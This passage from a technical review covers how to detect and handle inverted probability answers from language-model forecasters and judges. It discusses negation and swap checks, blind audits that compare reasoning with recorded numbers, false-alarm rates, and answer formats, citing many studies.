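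*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested general claims instead of forecasts. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 110% or less than 90% in 59 of 100 pairs, even though each probability was an average of five answers. Telling the model to think step by step lowered this only to 56 pairs.

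*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose an inversion leaves a forecaster giving a 10% probability both that an event will happen and that it won't. The forecaster sells a bet on each outcome at a price equal to its probability, and a winning bet pays $1. A trader can buy both bets for 20 cents, and exactly one will win, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of 80 cents.

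In the paper's version, called the arbitrage metric, prices move as the trader buys. When an outcome occurs, a trader who moved its price receives ln(new price/old price) dollars. The best trade here raises both prices from 10% to 50%. The bet on whichever outcome occurs earns ln(0.5/0.1), or $1.61. In the other market, the correct answer is "no", and the trade lowered its price from 90% to 50%. That costs ln(0.9/0.5), or $0.59, leaving a guaranteed profit of $1.02.

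For a single inversion, this profit is −ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)), or $0.29 at 75% and $3.23 at 99%. The paper's tolerance is a profit of just under one cent, which lets an inverted forecast between about 45% and 55% pass. The metric also gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% allow a profit of one cent, while answers of 89% and 1% allow almost six cents, although both pairs add up to a total 10 points from 100%.

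OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of pairs based on news articles. It failed about as often (56% and 53%) when the second question just paraphrased the first. If the model inverted 1% of its answers, inversions would account for about one in 27 of its negation failures.

The negation check alone is also an unreliable guide to accuracy, partly because a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass every time. Across the forecasters in the study, larger negation errors went with worse Brier scores on the platform questions (correlation 0.60) but slightly better scores on the news questions (−0.36). All ten of the study's consistency checks combined were a much better guide, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency.

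### A limit on inversions in a recent forecaster

Newer models can do much better. FutureSearch says frontier agents rarely fail simple logical checks, and *Beyond Calibration* cites a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation check almost perfectly. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found large errors in an agent built on GPT-5.1 that searched the news before each forecast. Another model wrote a complement for each of nearly 1,600 questions. The average squared miss was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 22 percentage points.

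We can use that figure to estimate the largest possible share of pairs with an inversion. Inverting one forecast in a consistent pair produces a squared miss of (2*p* − 1)², which averages 1 − 4*B* for a well-calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of *B*. The agent's Brier score was 0.152, so an inversion would produce an average squared miss of about 0.39. If inversions caused the entire error, about 12% of pairs would contain one. The maximum is about 18% for questions from prediction markets and 4% or 5% for questions about economic and other datasets.

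When the researchers averaged ten runs of each question, the squared miss fell by 76%. It would have fallen by 90% if all the error came from independent variation between runs. So about 85% of the error must have come from that variation, and about 15% must have recurred in every run. On the same assumptions as before, this lowers the upper limit on inversions that recur in every run to about 2% of pairs. Inversions that happen only in some runs could still be part of the variation.

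The agent was also less accurate on the complements. Two forecasts that sum to one get the same Brier score, but the average score was 0.152 for the original questions and 0.176 for their complements. For inversions alone to produce this gap, the agent would have to invert about 6% more of its answers to complements. Other explanations are at least as plausible, such as more awkward wording in the complements or less useful search results.

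### A test on 480 pairs

*Beyond Calibration* examines negation errors in more detail. It compares Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels. In one group, for example, the models had to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, giving 480 pairs of questions.

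Qwen's probabilities came from two methods. The first-token readout computes a probability from the model's next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no". The other method takes the verbalized probability, which the model writes out as text.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
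| Yes to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| No to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Same-side rate | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

None of these failures is an inversion as defined here, because the models wrote no reasoning for their answers to contradict. Jev doesn't write any, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning. But the results show which patterns faults other than inversion can produce.

Qwen's verbalized answers come closest to the pattern that inversions would leave. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation usually summed to about one but were sometimes far off, and 70% of its answers were either 95% or 5%. When a model gives 95% to both a statement and its negation, the sum is 1.9, as it would be if the model had inverted one of two sound answers. However, random inversions should produce "yes to both" and "no to both" about equally often, since either answer can flip. The actual split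 was 47 to 10 in favor of "yes to both", which is far too uneven for random inversions, so whatever caused these failures tended to raise the probability of yes.

The first-token readout failed in the opposite direction, and the word "not" doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers reworded the complement questions without "not", asking instead whether the label was one of the other two, this readout's average miss rose from 0.293 to 0.343. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so consistent answers to the complement questions must average two thirds. Qwen's average was too low by 0.17 with "not" and by 0.23 without it. Its average for the individual labels was also too low, but by only 0.10.

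Double negatives don't explain the result either. Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express a negative, so "not contradiction" could confuse a model. Without those labels, Jev's average miss was 0.057 and the first-token readout's rose to 0.385. Jev also did better on 253 pairs where the two systems gave similar probabilities to the positive statement, with an average miss of 0.028 against the readout's 0.257. This comparison controls for confidence, which matters because probabilities near 0% or 100% leave less room for a mismatch.

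Jev's errors look least like inversions. An inversion would produce a miss of |2*p* − 1|, which grows with confidence, but Jev's misses shrank. They averaged 0.142 when its answer to the positive statement was within 20 points of 50%, and 0.018 when that answer was at least 40 points away. The first-token readout's average miss was about the same at every level of confidence.

The study has no control for paraphrasing, so some of Jev's errors may come from rewording. Jev's answers to the two versions of the complement differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation error.

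### Rewriting the whole request

Imel and Qi (2026) included a paraphrase control in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* They studied simulations in which each agent sees a claim, its own earlier probability and its neighbors' probabilities, and then reports a new probability. To create the complementary request, they replaced the claim with its complement and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. The evidence stayed the same, so the probabilities reported for the two requests should sum to one.

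Across 2,304 requests based on a running simulation, the probabilities reported by the small model Qwen3-4B summed to 1.18 on average. A fixed tendency to say yes can't explain this, because the average sum fell to 0.89 when the agents saw the original source text again. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.33.

A more controlled test used 24 invented situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a sealed box with a token that is either red or blue. "The token is blue" is the complement of "the token is red" but contains no negative word. All three models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, still gave inconsistent answers. The average inconsistency was two to ten times as large as the change from paraphrasing a claim. When the second claim was changed to "the token is not red", two models became less consistent and the third became more consistent.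 In a smaller test, averaging 80 samples per request didn't remove the inconsistency.

Some of these failures were large enough to be inversions. In one version of the test, the request included an error-free record of the token's color, so the right answers were 0% and 100%. Qwen was perfectly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs, but its average miss over all the pairs was 0.17. The other 73 pairs must therefore have missed by about 0.67 on average, compared with the miss of 1 that a single inversion would give.

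But the agents also saw their own earlier probability and the reports of four peers, and a model that gave those numbers too much weight could miss by a similar amount without an inversion. The models returned only a number, so there is no reasoning to check. They are less likely than usual to have misunderstood what the number should measure, because the instructions expressly ruled out confidence in the response and the probability of an alternative claim.

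### Checks for swapped candidates

The negation check can miss a referent inversion or make it look like a polarity inversion, so we also need to ask about the other candidates. When only two outcomes are possible, swapping the names is enough. Imel and Qi's controlled test included this swap in one of its six groups of situations, using "A before B" and "B before A". Three groups, including this one, contained most of Qwen's inconsistencies when the record was visible. The other two involved numerical thresholds and set membership, with no names to swap, so the result doesn't show that Qwen was confusing A with B.

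Swapping names needs more care when a third outcome is possible. In the football match, A has a 25% chance of beating B and B has a 50% chance of beating A, so the correct answers sum to 75%, and the remaining 25% is the chance of a draw. If the model gives B's 50% in answer to both questions, the answers sum to 100%. Someone who forgot about the draw would accept these answers and reject the correct ones as inconsistent.

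Adding a question about the draw solves this problem. The correct answers are then 25%, 25% and 50%, which sum to 100%, while the inverted set sums to 125%. In general, giving one candidate another's probability changes the total by the difference between the two probabilities, so the error is hard to find in a long list of candidates with similar chances.

Checking that the probabilities sum to 100% also fails to detect an exchange, where the model gives A's probability to B and B's to A. A question that combines two outcomes can reveal it. If the model's reasoning supports 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for a draw, "Will A win or draw?" should get 50%, but the exchanged answers imply 75% (50% for A plus 25% for a draw).

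A tendency to overrate or underrate every candidate can hide a single inversion. In *Beyond Calibration*, the sum of Jev's probabilities for the three labels averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. The sum from Qwen's first-token readout averaged 0.71. Combined questions also had errors. Jev's answers to "either of these two labels" fell 14 points short of the sum of its separate answers.

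Totals were even less reliable for the GPT-5.1 agent in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When the researchers divided the possible outcomes into three or more separate questions, the total was typically about 47 points away from 100%, so the 25-point error in the football example wouldn't stand out. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by only 21%, compared with 76% for the negation check, so most of this error recurred from run to run.

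### Swapping the order of answers for a judge

For an LLM judge that compares two responses, the equivalent check is to show them in the opposite order. The verdicts can be compared only after matching each label to its response, because a judge that prints [A] both times has chosen a different response each time. Without this step, a judge that consistently chose the same response would appear to reverse itself. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses probabilities and converts them after the swap so that both refer to the same response.

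Verdicts can change between runs even when the order stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran judges ten times on identical inputs with settings that should minimize randomness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time on one benchmark, and about 40% of the time on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped only 0.13% of the time. In a pilot study, one judge's flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other. A single changed verdict after a swap is therefore weak evidence of either position bias or an inversion, so the judge should be run several times in each order.

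Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or whichever comes second, should also appear across many comparisons. Suppose a judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 2.20 and 0.41. If the bias is equally strong in both positions, the average, 1.30, is the judge's preference without the bias, equivalent to a probability of 79%. Half the difference between them, 0.90, is the size of the bias.

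If the judge gives 90% in one order and 10% in the other, the same calculation implies no preference and a very strong bias, but a single inverted verdict would produce the same numbers. Other comparisons can distinguish the two explanations, because a strong bias would affect many of them in the same direction, while an occasional inversion would leave most of them consistent.

Ba and colleagues fit a model that predicts each judge's probability from what the other judges on a panel said about the same item. The model estimates how strongly the panel prefers each response, each judge's general tendencies and the effect of changing the order of the responses. If the prediction is 90% and the judge also gives 90%, their measure of disagreement (cross-entropy) is 0.33. If the judge gives 10% instead, it is 2.08, so a confident inversion by one judge should stand out. The full method combines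 this measure with two others but leaves many errors undetected. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority vote was wrong 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time in the half that the method rated as safest.

Swapping the order of the responses can't expose a judge that always prints the label of the response it considers worse, because it chooses the same wrong response in both orders. In Ba and colleagues' model, every judge's verdicts must rise with the panel's preference, so the model can't represent this fault directly. Comparing the judge with the rest of the panel would still reveal a conflict, unless the other judges made the same mistake.

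### Separating an inversion from other failures

Asking two more questions can explain many failed negation checks. One rewords the original question without changing its direction, and the other describes the complement without a negative word. The table shows illustrative probabilities that a model might state under different faults for an event with a 10% chance.

| Fault | Will it happen? | Same question, reworded | Will it fail to happen? | Complement in positive words |
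|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| One inverted answer | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Overlooking "fail to" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Tendency to say yes | 30% | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity to wording | 10% | 25% | 75% | 95% |
| All answers inverted | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With an occasional inversion, one answer conflicts with the other three and is close to one minus the probability they imply. Asking that question again should usually give the sound answer. A polarity inversion has a clear cause when the model overlooks a negative word. The same wording will then fail repeatedly, and other questions with that wording probably will too.

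A tendency to say yes raises all four answers. A question with options, such as "Which is more likely, A: it happens, or B: it doesn't?", avoids this because it can't be answered yes. The model may still favor A or B regardless of what each option says, so the order of the options should vary. If the answers are scattered, repeating each question several times shows whether the wording affects them or they vary just as much when the wording stays the same.

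*OptimismBench* (2026) is a benchmark for forecasting bias. The negation check would miss an optimistic bias that is consistent across questions about success and failure. Suppose a rocket launch has a 70% chance of success. An optimistic model might give 80% to success and 20% to failure, which sum to one. A model that tends to say yes might give 80% and 40%, which sum to more than one. The negation check catches only the second model, and detecting the first requires comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes. The two questions must also cover every possibility, since a postponed launch might count as neither success nor failure.

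None of these questions helps when the model inverts every answer. Detecting this requires reading the reasoning or comparing many forecasts with what happened.

### Why averaging is a poor repair

The simplest way to make an inconsistent pair consistent is to average one answer with one minus the other. If a model gives *q*₀ to an event and *q*₁ to its complement, the repaired forecast for the event is (*q*₀ + 1 − *q*₁)/2. The repaired forecasts for the event and its complement always sum to one. Imel and Qi show that the repaired forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the two original answers. If the original answers' sum differs from one by *δ*, the repaired score is lower than that average by *δ*²/4.

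When one of the two answers is inverted, however, the repaired forecast is always 50%. If the event has a 90% chance and the model reports 10% for both the event and its complement, the formula gives (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for the sound answer and 0.73 for the inverted one, an average of 0.41. The repair improves this to 0.25, which is still worse than keeping the sound answer. A repair based on the trade in the arbitrage example has the same problem, because the trader also moved both prices to 50%.

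Imel and Qi also tested averaging in simulations where each repaired forecast became part of the next round's requests. The table shows the Brier scores after five rounds when the models could see the evidence.

| Model | Original wording | Complementary wording | Repaired by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

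Averaging beat both wordings only for Gemma. For the other two models, its error was roughly double that of the better wording. Similarly, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* used arbitrage to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, which became more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

Averaging the two answers is reasonable when they differ by a few points, since the difference is probably noise. When they are far apart and on the same side of 50%, asking again or reading the reasoning behind each answer makes more sense.

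*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* shows that using the reasoning from related questions can improve forecasts more than consistency alone. Adjusting the GPT-5.1 agent's forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The researchers also trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the answers and reasoning for a group of related questions. This model improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency. When trained without the reasoning, it removed nearly as much inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.7%.

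## Can a second reader find the inversion by comparing the reasoning with the answer?

A second reader, either a person or another language model, can find many inversions, because the written reasoning often makes clear which outcome the model favored. But if only 1% of answers are inverted, even a reader who is right 95% of the time will flag more sound answers than inverted ones. Reversing every flagged answer would therefore create more inversions than it fixed.

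### The blind audit

Before the audit, someone has to write down what the recorded number should measure, which for the football match is the probability that A wins. They then remove the recorded number from the model's output. If the reasoning ends with "so the probability is 75%", they have to remove that sentence too, or the reader will copy the number. They should keep earlier figures for a named outcome, such as "B wins about half of these matches", because these are evidence of what the model concluded.

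The reader gets the question and the remaining text, and reports which outcome the reasoning favors and what range of probabilities it supports for each outcome. The reader should not make a new forecast, and needs the option of answering "can't tell". Boppana and colleagues used a similar reader to find where a model's text revealed its answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a multiple-choice question and part of another model's reasoning, and required it to name one of the four options or answer "N/A". The "N/A" option made Gemini less likely to solve the question on its own.

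The last step is to compare the recorded number with the reader's ranges. Suppose the model wrote that A has two forwards injured, that bookmakers favor B, and that a win for A would be a mild surprise, about as likely as a draw. A reader might give A 20–30%, a draw 20–30% and B 45–55%. A recorded 75% for A is in the 70–80% range for A not winning, which points to a polarity inversion. A recorded 50% is in B's range, which points to a referent inversion. A recorded 40% is in none of these ranges, so hedging or a copying slip is more likely.

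Some matches will be coincidences. In this example, the ranges for B and for A not winning cover 20 of the 90 points outside A's range, so a wrong number chosen at random would land in one of them about 22% of the time. In a list of 20 candidates, almost any small number will match some candidate's range. A suspected referent inversion in a long list therefore needs stronger evidence, such as an exact match with the figure the reasoning gives for another candidate.

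The reader should see the reasoning before the recorded number, because the number can influence their interpretation. Someone who sees 75% first may notice that it is the chance of A not winning and accept it as reasonable. The summary-comparison experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated?* showed how strongly a visible label can sway an LLM judge. Nobody appears to have measured how many inversions a reader misses for this reason.

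### Auditors that see the answer

Many automatic auditors are given the answer along with the reasoning. The prompt in *SAIL-RL* (2025), for example, gives a model both and has it check whether the answer follows from the reasoning. It instructs the model not to judge whether the reasoning is true, so "1+1=3" followed by the answer 3 counts as consistent. A blind audit needs the same rule, or the reader will flag consistent answers because they seem wrong.

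Zhang and colleagues had judges check responses against criteria, then gave an auditor (GPT-OSS-120B) the response, the criterion, and the judge's critique and verdict. A "true" verdict counted as consistent only if the critique supported every required part of the criterion, while a "false" verdict counted as consistent if the critique identified at least one missing or insufficient part. A score from 0 to 10 had to reasonably summarize the critique, allowing for small differences. If the critique was too vague to support the verdict or score, the two counted as inconsistent.

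These rules cover much more than inversions. Suppose a criterion requires a response to mention a drug's dose and side effects, and the judge writes "true" but comments only on the dose. The auditor should mark this inconsistent, even though nothing is reversed and the verdict may be right.

The audit was still useful for comparing formats. In seven of eight settings, true-or-false verdicts agreed with their critiques more often than scores did. Asking about all the criteria at once substantially reduced consistency for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, but had mixed effects on GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the auditor. It comes from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, so the two may misread a criterion in the same way.

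*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a blind audit. Twelve judges compared pairs of responses in seven languages. A model that classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another then inferred each verdict (A, B or a tie) from the judge's rationale. The inferred verdict matched the judge's recorded verdict 86.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

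The remaining 13% and 29% include the automatic reader's own mistakes and confusions between a tie and a preference, so they are not inversion rates. A human check of 465 rationales found that the reader underestimated consistency when the judge's verdict was wrong. In an inversion audit, this flaw would make some badly reasoned verdicts look reversed. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges can write rationales that fully support wrong verdicts, so a verdict can pass the audit and still be wrong.

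### How accurate readers are

Readers agree closely when the text has one of two clear conclusions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a language model and two people read 100 pieces of reasoning and decided whether each mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance) was 0.94 between the model and each person, and 0.96 between the two people.

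Simple agreement rates can be misleading when readers are looking for something rare. If 1% of forecasts are inverted, a reader who never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Schröder and colleagues compared a model's labels for 196 forecast rationales with a person's. On whether a rationale made generic, unsupported claims, the labels matched 83.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.10 because such claims were rare.

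An audit therefore needs to measure how often it misses inverted answers and how often it flags sound ones. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a similar task. Its auditor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and human reviewers checked whether the same 500 answers followed from the reasoning. The reviewers found 80 that didn't. The auditor caught 71 of these (89%) and also flagged 10 of the 420 sound answers (2.4%). The 80 failures include any answer the reasoning didn't support, not only inversions, so the auditor might catch a larger or smaller share of inversions.

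Developers can test an auditor on their own data by reversing some sound answers on purpose and counting how many the auditor finds. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) shows why testing on known cases is worthwhile. The researchers asked LLM judges a follow-up question to find out whether they had recognized conflicting evidence. Each judge had to answer "yes" at least 70% of the time where it had itself reported a conflict, and less than 50% of the time where the evidence was one-sided. Two of the four judges failed the first requirement, so the researchers excluded those judges' follow-up answers from the main claim.

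### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are inverted, and the auditor is right 95% of the time on both inverted and sound answers. It flags 95 of the inverted answers, but also 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

| Answers flagged by | Inverted | Sound | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 95 | 495 | 16% |
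| Two independent readers | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two readers who share half their false alarms | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| One reader, large gaps only | 63 | 50 | 56% |

The auditor tested by Liu and colleagues has the same problem. In their sample, where 16% of the answers were faulty, 71 of its 81 flags were correct (88%). If only 1% of answers were inverted and its error rates stayed the same, 27% of its flags would be correct. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 44%, because 10 false alarms among 420 sound answers are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 1% and 4%.

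Auditors in other fields also raise many false alarms. In *LegalWiz* (2025), an automatic detector found 81.6% of the self-contradictions in legal documents, but only 37.3% of its flags were correct. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested seven LLM validators on a grammar benchmark in which 5.5% of the sentence pairs were faulty. The best one found 39% of the faulty pairs, and 19% of its flags were correct.

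A second reader helps most when it makes mistakes independently of the first. Two independent readers would both flag about 90 of the inverted answers and only 25 of the sound ones. But an ambiguous sentence that misled the first reader may well mislead the second. If the second reader repeats half of the first reader's false alarms, only 27% of the answers they both flag are inverted.

Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second reader. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a model judged twice whether each of 200 pieces of reasoning contained false premises, and it gave the same answer 92% of the time. The less common answer, that there were no false premises, was less stable. The model gave that answer for 45 pieces on the first run and reversed 12 of them on the second, compared with 4 of the other 155. A repeat run may therefore remove some accidental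 flags, but it won't reliably correct a misreading.

Different models can share mistakes too. Schröder and colleagues tested seven models from seven companies and found that their match probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Under every combination of settings, all seven predicted that Portugal would win its World Cup group, but Colombia won it. The models were forecasting rather than auditing answers, but these results are still a good reason to use a person as the second reader.

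Having people read only the flagged answers is fairly cheap. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that checking whether a rationale is grounded costs about 1.7 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 60 cents with three people. A model could therefore screen the 20,000 or so forecasts from Metaculus's own bots for $340. If it flagged 5.9% of them, as in the example, people could check the flagged forecasts for about $710, instead of $12,000 for all the forecasts. Astra was also stricter than the people in that study. In 33 of their 42 disagreements, it rejected a rationale that most of the people had accepted.

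Flagging only large gaps between the stated and implied probabilities also reduces false alarms. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 15% when the model meant 30% creates a gap of only 15 points, whereas inverting a 90% forecast creates a gap of 80. A minimum gap of 40 points still catches polarity inversions of forecasts of at least 70% or at most 30%. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that this threshold keeps two thirds of the real flags and a tenth of the false ones. The inversions it misses affect the Brier score least.

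An auditor with many false alarms can still help estimate how common inversions are. We subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of all answers flagged, then divide by the share of inverted answers flagged minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, this is (5.9% − 5%)/(95% − 5%), or 1%. But if the false-alarm rate were 4%, the same number of flags would put the estimate at 2.1%. A developer would have to check thousands of sound answers to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough.

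### Reasoning that can't settle the question

Some forecasts have no written reasoning, so a reader has nothing to compare with the answer unless they repeat the request or probe the model's activations. Others have only vague reasoning. If the text calls an event "unlikely, though not out of the question", a careful reader might give a range of 5–35%. A recorded 60% is above that range but below 65–95%, the range expected for a reversed answer. These cases need their own category, such as the "unclear" label in Jin and Chen's code-review study.

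Balanced reasoning can make a one-sided verdict look reversed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges sometimes gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, even though they quoted evidence for both sides in the follow-up. The right verdict was "conflicting", so these judges were wrong but hadn't chosen the opposite of what their reasoning supported. An auditor that must say which side the reasoning favors could easily count some of these verdicts as inversions.

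Two parts of an answer can also point to different outcomes without a mistake. Schröder and colleagues also asked for the most likely score. A 1–1 draw can be the most likely score at 12% even if A has a 45% chance of winning, because A can win by many different scores. The most likely score and the most likely outcome disagreed in 16% to 38% of forecasts, depending on the prompt and web access. A reader who treated the predicted score as the model's favored outcome would therefore raise many false alarms.

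The audit also misses errors that occur before the model reaches its conclusion. Suppose the model confuses the teams from the start, describes B's form under A's name and concludes that A has a 50% chance. The reasoning supports 50% for A and the model recorded 50%, so the reader sees no mismatch. To find this error, the reader would have to check the facts separately, such as which team has the injured forwards.

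An auditor may also repeat the model's misreading. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some of the judges' criteria describe bad behavior, such as "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct verdict for an accurate response is "false", but a judge that overlooks "fails to" will explain that the response is accurate and write "true". An auditor that overlooks the same words will find the explanation and verdict consistent. To prevent this, a person can reword the criterion for the auditor as "gives the user accurate information", and software can reverse the expected verdict.

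### Whether to correct, ask again or discard

Reversing a sound 90% forecast worsens its expected score by as much as correcting an inverted one improves it. Automatically reversing flagged answers therefore helps only if more than half of them are inverted. With the single reader in the table, reversing all 590 flagged answers would correct 95 inversions and create 495 new ones. The reader missed five others, so the record would contain 500 inverted answers instead of 100. With two independent readers, it would contain about 35.

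A correction is justified when the reasoning gives an explicit probability for the event, the recorded number clearly belongs to another outcome, and a second reader agrees. The replacement should be the probability in the reasoning, as in FutureSearch's corrections of copying slips. Subtracting the recorded number from 100% works only for polarity inversions. If the model recorded outcome B's 50% as outcome A's probability, subtraction gives 50% again, although the reasoning supports 25% for A.

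If the reasoning has a clear direction but no figure, or if the readers disagree, it is better to ask the model again. The new request should use the same information as the original and shouldn't mention the suspected error. The developer should accept the new answer even if the auditor disagrees with it. Repeating the request until the auditor agrees with the answer would replace the model's forecast with the auditor's opinion.

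Discarding flagged answers makes the most sense for training data. Removing all 590 flagged labels would leave only five inverted ones among 9,410, although if most of the flags were on one kind of question, the model would have little training data left on that subject. In a benchmark, discarding answers lets a forecaster avoid questions it handled badly. An unusable answer should count as a missing forecast, with the same penalty for every forecaster. Letting a language model decide which *questions* to remove can also make a benchmark easier for language models, a risk named in the title of the grammar study.

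An inversion is also a real failure of the model being tested, so a benchmark should keep the original score as its main result and publish the corrected score separately. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the error came from the last step.

### Why correcting only bad scores is misleading

Correcting only the forecasts that scored badly makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's reasoning supports 90% for each of 100 events, but it records 10% for all of them, and 90 of the events happen. The forecasts for those 90 events each get a Brier score of 0.81, while the other ten score 0.01 by luck. Correcting only the 90 bad forecasts would bring all 100 scores to 0.01, whereas correcting every forecast would give an average of 0.09.

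False alarms make the bias larger. Suppose 10,000 forecasts were all meant to be 90% or 10%, with 1% inverted and otherwise well calibrated. About 1,080 of them score 0.81, of which 90 are inverted and 990 are sound forecasts where the unlikely outcome happened. The 95% auditor flags about 86 of the inverted forecasts and 50 of the sound ones. Nearly two thirds of its flags are correct, so the audit looks successful.

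Reversing all of the flagged forecasts lowers the average Brier score from 0.0964 to 0.0856. The same model would have scored 0.0900 if it had never inverted anything, so the audit makes a model with inversions look better than one without them. The difference of 0.0044 is slightly larger than the gap between the second- and fifth-ranked agents in FutureSearch's comparison.

To avoid this bias, evaluators should choose which answers to audit before the outcomes are known, or at least without looking at the scores, and apply the same rules to every flagged answer. Schröder and colleagues handled badly formatted forecasts similarly, allowing at most one repair request for each invalid response and keeping the original and a record of every change.

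## Which ways of asking for an answer prevent inversions?

Nobody appears to have compared how often inversions occur under different answer formats, so we don't know whether any format prevents them. But some formats make inversions easier to notice. The most promising has the model restate the event in words before it gives the number. Checking that the probabilities sum to one is easier, but it can't detect swapped probabilities because swapping them doesn't change the sum.

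### Four formats for the same forecast

Suppose the question is whether A will beat B, and the model's reasoning supports a 25% chance that A will. The table shows what the model might record in each format and what a reader could notice without checking the reasoning.

| Format | Sound answer | Possible inverted answer | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | 25% | 75% | nothing |
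| Answer plus confidence | No, 75% | No, 25% | confidence below 50% |
| One field per outcome | {"YES": 0.25, "NO": 0.75} | {"YES": 0.75, "NO": 0.25} | nothing |
| Event restated | A wins: 25% | A does not win: 75% | the wrong event |

Asking for an answer and a confidence allows a simple check for inversions. The model should choose the most likely answer, so its confidence should be at least 50% on a yes-or-no question. With *K* possible answers, it should be at least 1/*K*, because the largest of *K* probabilities that sum to one can't be below their average. "No, 25%" breaks this rule, which suggests that the model gave the probability of Yes as its confidence. But the check would miss the inversion if the model wrote "Yes, 75%" after the same reasoning.

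This format also requires a conversion, since "No" with a confidence of 0.9 means a 0.1 probability of Yes.

With more than two outcomes, the conversion requires a guess about how to divide the remaining probability. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it equally to score a forecasting model that gives only an answer and a confidence *u*. The named outcome gets *u*, and each of the others gets (1 − *u*)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of outcomes. In the match, "B" at 50% becomes 25% for A and 25% for a draw, which happens to match the reasoning. If the reasoning had supported 40% for A and 10% for a draw, the conversion would still give A 25%, which would misstate the model's forecast without inverting it.

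When the model gives each outcome's probability in its own field, no conversion is necessary, and the sum reveals an error in a single field. For example, {"YES": 0.9, "NO": 0.9} sums to 1.8. The sum doesn't reveal swapped values, though, because {"YES": 0.1, "NO": 0.9} sums to 1 whether the reasoning supports 10% or 90% for YES. Normalization, which divides each number by the total, leaves the swapped answer unchanged and turns the two 0.9s into 0.5s, which hides the error. Software should therefore check the sum before normalizing and keep the original numbers.

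### Labels copied word for word

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this format in a benchmark of 230 prediction-market events. The model reasons first and then writes its probabilities in JSON, a standard format for labeled data. For yes-or-no questions, the labels must be exactly "YES" and "NO". For other questions, the model must copy each label from the question, including spaces, punctuation and capitals.

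Exact labels make clear which outcome each probability refers to, but a small copying error can make the score much worse. In the prompt's example, Manchester City FC has 33%, a draw 17% and Leeds United FC 50%. If City wins, this forecast scores 0.73 on the benchmark's version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all outcomes. If the model had written "Manchester City" without "FC", the software would count the 33% as a forecast for some other outcome and give the actual winner a probability of zero, which would worsen the score to 1.39.

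The prompt also tells the model to read the question's rules closely, because "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning". This warns directly against inversions, though the Brier score doesn't literally work that way. Ye and colleagues compared models, tools and memory but didn't test the prompt without the warning, so we can't tell whether it helps.

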